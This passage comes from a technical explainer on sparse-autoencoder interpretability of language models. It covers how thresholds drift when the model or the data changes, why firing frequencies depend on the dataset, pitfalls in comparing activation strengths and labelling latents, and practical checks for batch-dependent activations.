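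Gupte and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the language model. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each time on text that the previous version had generated, and trained control models on real text for just as long. They then applied the original autoencoders, without retraining them, to every version. On Pythia, the gap in L0 between the two series widened with each round for every autoencoder width and design tested. On Gemma, there was little change at layer 5, a moderate gap at layer 12 and a large one at layer 19. All versions processed the same kind of web text, so a change in the model alone can make a threshold outdated.

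Training the autoencoders further on the new vectors removed most of the gap in L0, although some remained, especially for JumpReLU. The researchers caution that growing variance can't be the whole explanation. In their simplified model, equal growth in all directions leaves the best dictionary unchanged, so it wouldn't explain why further training helped.

A fixed threshold at least makes such changes visible, because L0 rises or falls when the vectors no longer match those used for calibration. Batch selection activates an average of k latents on any text, however unlike the training data, so L0 stays the same.

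### Firing frequency depends on the dataset

A latent's firing frequency depends on the dataset as well as the latent. For example, a latent for Arabic script might fire on 90% of Arabic tokens and 0.005% of all others. In a training mixture with 0.13% Arabic, it would fire on about 0.12% of tokens, which is unremarkable. In an Arabic newspaper, it would fire on 90% of tokens and count as dense by the usual cut-off of 10%. In a collection of English novels, it would fire on 0.005%, low enough to count as dead under the cut-off that Barez and colleagues mention.

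Published activation frequencies mean little without the dataset and the selection rule. A researcher choosing which latents to study may discard "dead" latents after scanning English text and lose the ones that matter for Arabic, or discard dense latents after scanning a narrow dataset and lose the ones most specific to that dataset's subject.

### Comparing sizes

If two latents fire on a word at 6 and 3, and their decoder directions have length 1, the first adds a vector twice as long to the reconstruction. This doesn't mean the first concept is twice as present, because different latents can have different ranges of activation. One latent's activations might mostly lie between 3 and 4, and another's between 3 and 60, so an activation of 4 is near the top of the range for the first and near the bottom for the second. It is more informative to give each activation as a percentile of that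 latent's own nonzero activations, measured on a named dataset.

The lowest nonzero activation also differs between designs. A ReLU latent can fire at 0.01. With a BatchTopK threshold of 2.83, no latent can have an activation between 0 and 2.83, so an activation of 3 means the latent only just fired. A zero means the latent's value before thresholding could have been anything up to 2.83. Each JumpReLU latent has its own lowest nonzero activation, and these may be far apart.

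Comparisons between tokens have a similar problem if the autoencoder normalises its inputs. Elimadi rescaled every vector to a length of √768 (about 27.7) before encoding it, and reversed the scaling after decoding. If one token's original vector is twice as long as another's, the same activation represents twice as much of the direction in the longer vector. The activation measures the latent's share of the vector, so a user who wants the absolute amount has to restore the original scale.

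### Strong examples and weak activations

The common practice of naming a latent after the texts on which it fires most strongly can be misleading. In one of Quirke and colleagues' TopK transcoders for SmolLM2-135M, a latent's stronger activations all fell inside explanatory comments in Python code, but in the bottom three tenths of its range it fired on a wide variety of text unrelated to code. Someone who saw only the top examples would call it a code latent and would be wrong about many of its weak activations. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent also had weak activations that didn't fit its label.

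Quirke and colleagues' automated test partly avoids the mistake, because it draws examples evenly from ten levels of strength. A language model writes a description from 40 of these examples, then tries to tell 50 texts on which the latent fires from 50 random texts on which it doesn't. But random texts rarely contain the same concept, so a high score doesn't show that the latent fires on every instance of it. One latent with a perfect score fired on "search", "looking" and similar words, but didn't fire on several other instances of such words in the examples.

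Weak activations also depend the most on the batch. Among B's pre-activations, only the 3 and the 2 were kept in some of the three batches and set to zero in others, while the 4 was kept in all of them. A weak activation recorded with batch selection on may not reflect the concept in the latent's name, and it may be zero in another batch.

Quirke and colleagues' binary latents have no strengths to misread, but on SmolLM2-135M they were slightly less interpretable than ordinary latents once the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fires. The binary latents also predicted their targets less accurately and did more damage to the language model's predictions.

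The weighted score is more relevant for reading a single input, because a reader sees each latent in proportion to how often it fires.

On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary latents scored higher than ordinary latents even after weighting. In a test of whether a highlighted word is one that activated the latent, they scored 0.80, compared with 0.66 for ordinary latents. This result comes from a single training run, while the smaller model's results average three. Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary latents for most purposes. If they are right that removing strengths only moves information into dense latents, weak activations carry information even when nobody can say what it is, and deleting them all would leave a tidier but less complete picture.

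### Checks to run before interpreting an activation

The most direct check is to place one input in several batches and require identical activations:

1. Save one token's vector from the language model, so that the test involves only the autoencoder and any scaling of its inputs.
2. Encode the vector alone, among shuffled tokens from varied texts, among tokens from its own prompt, among vectors with unusually weak pre-activations, and among vectors with unusually strong ones.
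3. Compare its activations across all five batches. The same latents should fire with the same values, apart from tiny rounding differences.

The extreme batches are essential. In the example, B has activations of 4 and 3 both alone and alongside A and C, so a test with only those two batches would miss that B's activations depend on the batch.

If an input's activations change from batch to batch but its pre-activations don't, the autoencoder is probably still ranking entries across the batch. If the pre-activations change too, the likely cause is a batch statistic, such as a batch mean subtracted from the inputs or a normalisation layer left in training mode. Low-precision arithmetic can also switch a latent on or off, but only if its pre-activation is almost exactly at the threshold.

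A second test checks the whole process from text to activations by encoding a prompt, adding a paragraph to the end, and encoding it again. If the language model processes text from left to right, the activations on the original words should stay the same.

An autoencoder can pass both tests and still have an unsuitable threshold, so users should also measure mean L0 on their own texts. If mean L0 equals k exactly in every batch, the ranking is still on. If it is far from its value on the calibration data, the texts or the language model probably differ too much from those used for calibration, and the threshold needs recalibrating on a large, varied sample that resembles the users' texts. Raising and lowering the threshold by 10% then shows which conclusions depend on its exact value.

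When a conclusion depends on a latent, it also helps to read examples from the latent's full range of activation strengths, along with texts that contain the supposed concept but don't activate it. The pre-activations on those texts show whether the latent narrowly missed the threshold or didn't respond at all.
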